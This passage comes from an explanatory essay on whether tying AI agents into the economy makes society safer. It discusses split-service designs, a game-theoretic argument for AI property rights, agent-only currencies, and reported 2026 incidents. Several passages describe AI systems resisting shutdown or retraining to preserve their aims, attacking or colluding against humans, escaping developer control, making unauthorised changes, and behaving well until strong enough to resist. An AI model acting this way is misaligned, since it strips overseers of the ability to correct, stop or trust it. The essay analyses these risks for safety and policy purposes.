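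On this view, integration can be safe because most of the AI systems connected to the economy are narrow and replaceable. Specialised systems can also check one another. They could in principle collude, but Drexler expects that developers can prevent this by using systems with different designs, training and information, and by limiting what they can communicate.

The retailer could split its purchasing agent along these lines. One service would rank offers, another would send orders only to suppliers that a person had registered, and another would pay only when the order, delivery record and invoice matched. Money would reach an invented supplier only if all three failed. If each failed independently on one attempt in 100, one attempt in a million would succeed. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploited a weakness that all three shared, at least one in 1,000 would succeed, no matter how reliable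 the services were otherwise.

Models from different developers may share weaknesses. Anthropic found the behaviour behind the Fable 5 suspension in other developers' models too. A second agent may also be a lenient supervisor, as the chief executive agent in Anthropic's vending business was. The evidence on collusion is mixed. In Andon Labs' competitive test, the models agreed on a minimum price, but one of them broke the agreement at once.

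Drexler's account has also been a poor forecast of what customers would buy. Customers like agents because they can hand over a whole job and leave it unsupervised. If the job is split into services, someone has to define each part and handle any tasks that no service covers, which is the work customers want to avoid. An agent that can call search, email and payment services combines their abilities in pursuit of one goal.

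Many agents are still made up of separate programs. The retailer's agent uses a smaller model to read invoices, and its payment account can have its own cap. An operator can therefore apply Drexler's limits to an agent it has bought by giving each job a budget and an end date and keeping the payment checks outside the model. His account is good design advice, but following it doesn't make the whole economy safe, because limited services can interact badly. The selling program in the Flash Crash had one task and a fixed number of contracts to sell, and it still made a market panic worse.

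### Trade in place of conflict

Splitting up the work is meant to keep AI systems from having long-term aims of their own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law should do if systems with such aims appear anyway. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose aims partly conflict with people's, and which have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. In their view, current systems don't qualify because people can still turn them off.

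Under present law an AI system is property. If its aims overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose aims overlap by 80%, and courts and police will back the owner. A system with any long-term aim has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the aim after deletion. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. An AI "attack" is anything that prevents people from pursuing their goals. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size:

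| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The structure is the same as in the example of the two retailers. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A right not to be deleted looks more promising, but it only transfers value from humans to AIs. To obey peacefully, AIs would need more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans would need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 in total, which is enough to satisfy both. If it were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both, although the two sides would still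 be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. A court reduces the value of cheating to 2, which makes honest trade the better choice.

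A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001:

| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | Each more than 5,000 |

Trading is now the best choice for a side that expects the other to trade. But attacking is still the best choice for a side that expects an attack, so war remains possible. How much trust peace requires depends on the value of trade. If trade is worth *X* in total and the other side will keep the peace with probability *q*, trading is better when

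*qX* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1,000 / (*X* − 4,000).

In Salib and Goldstein's model, 1,667 exchanges make peaceful trade worth 5,001 to each side, and each would have to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack before choosing peace itself. If trade is worth 10,000, each side has to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become worth far more than an attack. They also suggest granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak, so that people show they mean to cooperate by giving something up.

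The evidence offered for the model comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with one another have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most scholars of war find that trade between countries makes conflict less likely, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Both sides in all these cases were human and had broadly similar needs, so the evidence may not apply to AIs.

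### When taking pays better than trading

Trade restrains a party only while it expects to gain more by trading than by taking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing a later gain less than the same gain now. They expect that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if the parties discount heavily enough, no number would suffice. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). This exceeds the 5,000 gained by taking only if *d* is above 0.9994. The parties would therefore have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year if they trade once a day, or less than about 3% if they trade once a week.

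The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance after each exchange that trade will end for good, perhaps because a new government abolishes the AIs' rights. Each side can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than it would gain from a successful attack.

The reward for attacking could also grow as both sides become richer. Suppose *d* is 0.9999, so that future trade is always worth 30,000, and an attacker could seize half of what the other side has saved. If each side saves everything it earns, attacking becomes the better choice after about 16,700 exchanges, or 46 years at one a day. Peace could therefore last for decades and then fail, even if neither side's aims change.

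The model also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. For example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for more valuable work. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if the AI were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to keep the energy and let them die.

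Comparative advantage explains why trade can be better than no trade, but it doesn't show that trade is better than taking resources by force. That depends on who would win a fight and how much the fight would destroy. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from war, so it prefers any deal that offers more. If AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, they could expect about 90% from war, and humans about 5%. Both would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave humans with only 5% to 10% of all resources, which would be hard to distinguish from gradual disempowerment.

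Under the proposal, the retailer couldn't freeze an account that belonged to its agent, and it might owe damages for deleting the agent. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger if an AI used its wealth to become so powerful that it neither feared nor needed people. They think rights should come with duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight, and they expect that rights to reproduction or privacy would make people less safe. Fines and bans could enforce these duties, but only against a system that they would leave worse off.

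Today's economic integration also doesn't give AI systems the incentive that Salib and Goldstein describe. When Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, sells a book, the money belongs to the company behind the shop. Integration gives an agent like Luna more ways to affect the world, but no property that it could lose by misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore supports a change in the law that hasn't happened, and gives no reason to think that current integration makes anyone safer.

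### Planned and emergent markets

Law can also shape the markets in which agents trade, even if the agents own nothing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. They classify such markets by whether someone planned them or they emerged as agents spread, and by permeability, the degree to which events inside and outside can affect one another. The two distinctions give four kinds of market:

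| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A closed market for experiments, such as a simulated vending business | A designed market whose agents also deal with people and ordinary firms |
| **Emergent** | Agents that trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that simply join the human economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the last kind, emergent and highly permeable, unless somebody intervenes. They worry that a crash among agents could spread to everyone else, as the Flash Crash might have. They also expect that agents will negotiate faster and faster on behalf of their users, and that people with more capable agents will get better deals.

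One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same hotel room. One gives way, receives some of the currency from the other, and later spends it on something its own user cares about more. If the currency collapsed, users would lose what they held in it but not their wages. Regulators could supervise its exchange for ordinary money and so limit how far a crisis spreads.

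A barrier like this costs money and time. Suppose the retailer has to convert its agent's 200,000 dollars a week into credits, and the fees and checks take 1%, or 104,000 dollars a year. If a crash would cost the retailer 2 million dollars without the barrier and 200,000 with it, the barrier is worth its cost when the chance of a crash in a given year is above about 6%. Delays could add a lot to the cost, since a supplier with scarce stock might sell it to a buyer whose payment arrives sooner.

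Tightening the barrier further eventually defeats its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues say that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about an AI system under a dozen metres of concrete. Protection also depends on how much business goes through the market. A country could easily cope if prices fell by half in a market that handled 1% of its spending, but if the market handled 40%, the same fall would be a national emergency even with a barrier, because so many firms would depend on that market.

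No single firm can enforce the barrier. Tomašev and colleagues describe its permeability as a collective property that results from many people's choices. A retailer that kept its agent behind the barrier while its rivals' agents paid suppliers directly would bear the cost and get little of the protection. The businesses that convert credits into ordinary money are the most plausible enforcers, because they could limit or pause conversions if a regulator required it.

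But an agent with a company credit card does not need credits. To prevent such payments, banks and card networks would have to distinguish payments by agents from payments by people, which would be difficult if human helpers lent their names. A barrier would therefore work better on registered firms with ordinary agents than on a misaligned system with willing helpers. It would also do little to stop advice, software or stolen data from getting out, as these can leave without payment.

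So integration can be designed to make some failures, especially financial ones, less damaging. But Tomašev and colleagues expect the opposite unless governments and firms coordinate.

### Finding faults while they are still recoverable

A barrier can also hide faults that ordinary use would reveal. This is the basis for a more optimistic argument that people should connect AI systems to the economy while the systems are still weak enough to stop. Each small failure then gives operators a chance to fix a fault before it can do more harm.

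The incidents of 2026 seem to support this. The best-known ones arose in developers' own work rather than in commerce. Reported commercial cases include a wrongly cancelled place in a Pilates class. In the Hugging Face case, no customer had hired the agents, whether OpenAI was training the model or evaluating one it had already trained. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case on his weblog, concluded that OpenAI was training it, because the company's timeline mentions a training run and a reward signal.

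People also learned from the incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports stricter controls on the company's computer clusters and an alert system that summons a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI detected an escape much faster in September than in the summer, if California's complaint is accurate, but it was still slow to stop the run.

The main reply is that the developers' agents used the same kinds of tools and networks that commercial agents use. They reached the open internet, opened accounts and affected organisations that had no part in the work. A retailer can't assume that such effects will stay inside a laboratory, because they didn't stay there in 2026. (Commercial agents should still misbehave less often, because they normally have their safeguards on.)

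Slow detection also weakens the argument, because a fault is useful as a warning only if somebody notices it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises from April and June 2025 in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at a leading AI developer. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. They took place a year before the Hugging Face compromise, so at least some people had the warning without a real incident.

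Small faults help predict large ones only if both have similar causes. Suppose the retailer's agent makes seven unauthorised changes a year, and one in 1,000 such changes is disastrous. The retailer can expect more than 140 years of small warnings for each disaster, which should be enough. But a system that behaved well until it had enough money or access to resist would give no such warnings. The argument is therefore much stronger for malfunctions than for deliberate deception.

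Learning from use doesn't require deep integration either. The retailer could find many of its agent's faults in a trial with a low spending cap, while it still employs its buyers and can easily withdraw the agent.

Investigators could settle part of this dispute by comparing the same model, with the same tools, in developers' tests and in paid work. They would need to search both sets of records equally thoroughly, count the confirmed unauthorised effects on outsiders per million actions that could have reached an outsider in each setting, and record how much damage each effect did. To find out whether integration itself makes a difference, operators could randomly assign similar jobs to agents with narrow or wide permissions.

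The sample would have to be large. Anthropic's first search found one incident in 47,000 test runs. To be 95% confident that the rate in commercial runs was lower, investigators would have to examine about 141,000 of them and find no incidents. They would need more if the runs weren't independent. Even then, they would learn little about a disaster that happens once in a billion runs.

The incident figures from 2026 don't allow such a comparison. AISI's exercise and Anthropic's first search covered only tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's daily count of reported incidents doesn't include the number of agents at work. Anthropic's larger search presumably mixed agents with and without internet access. The four outside evaluators to whom OpenAI has promised deeper access might be able to make the comparison if that access includes records of paid work.
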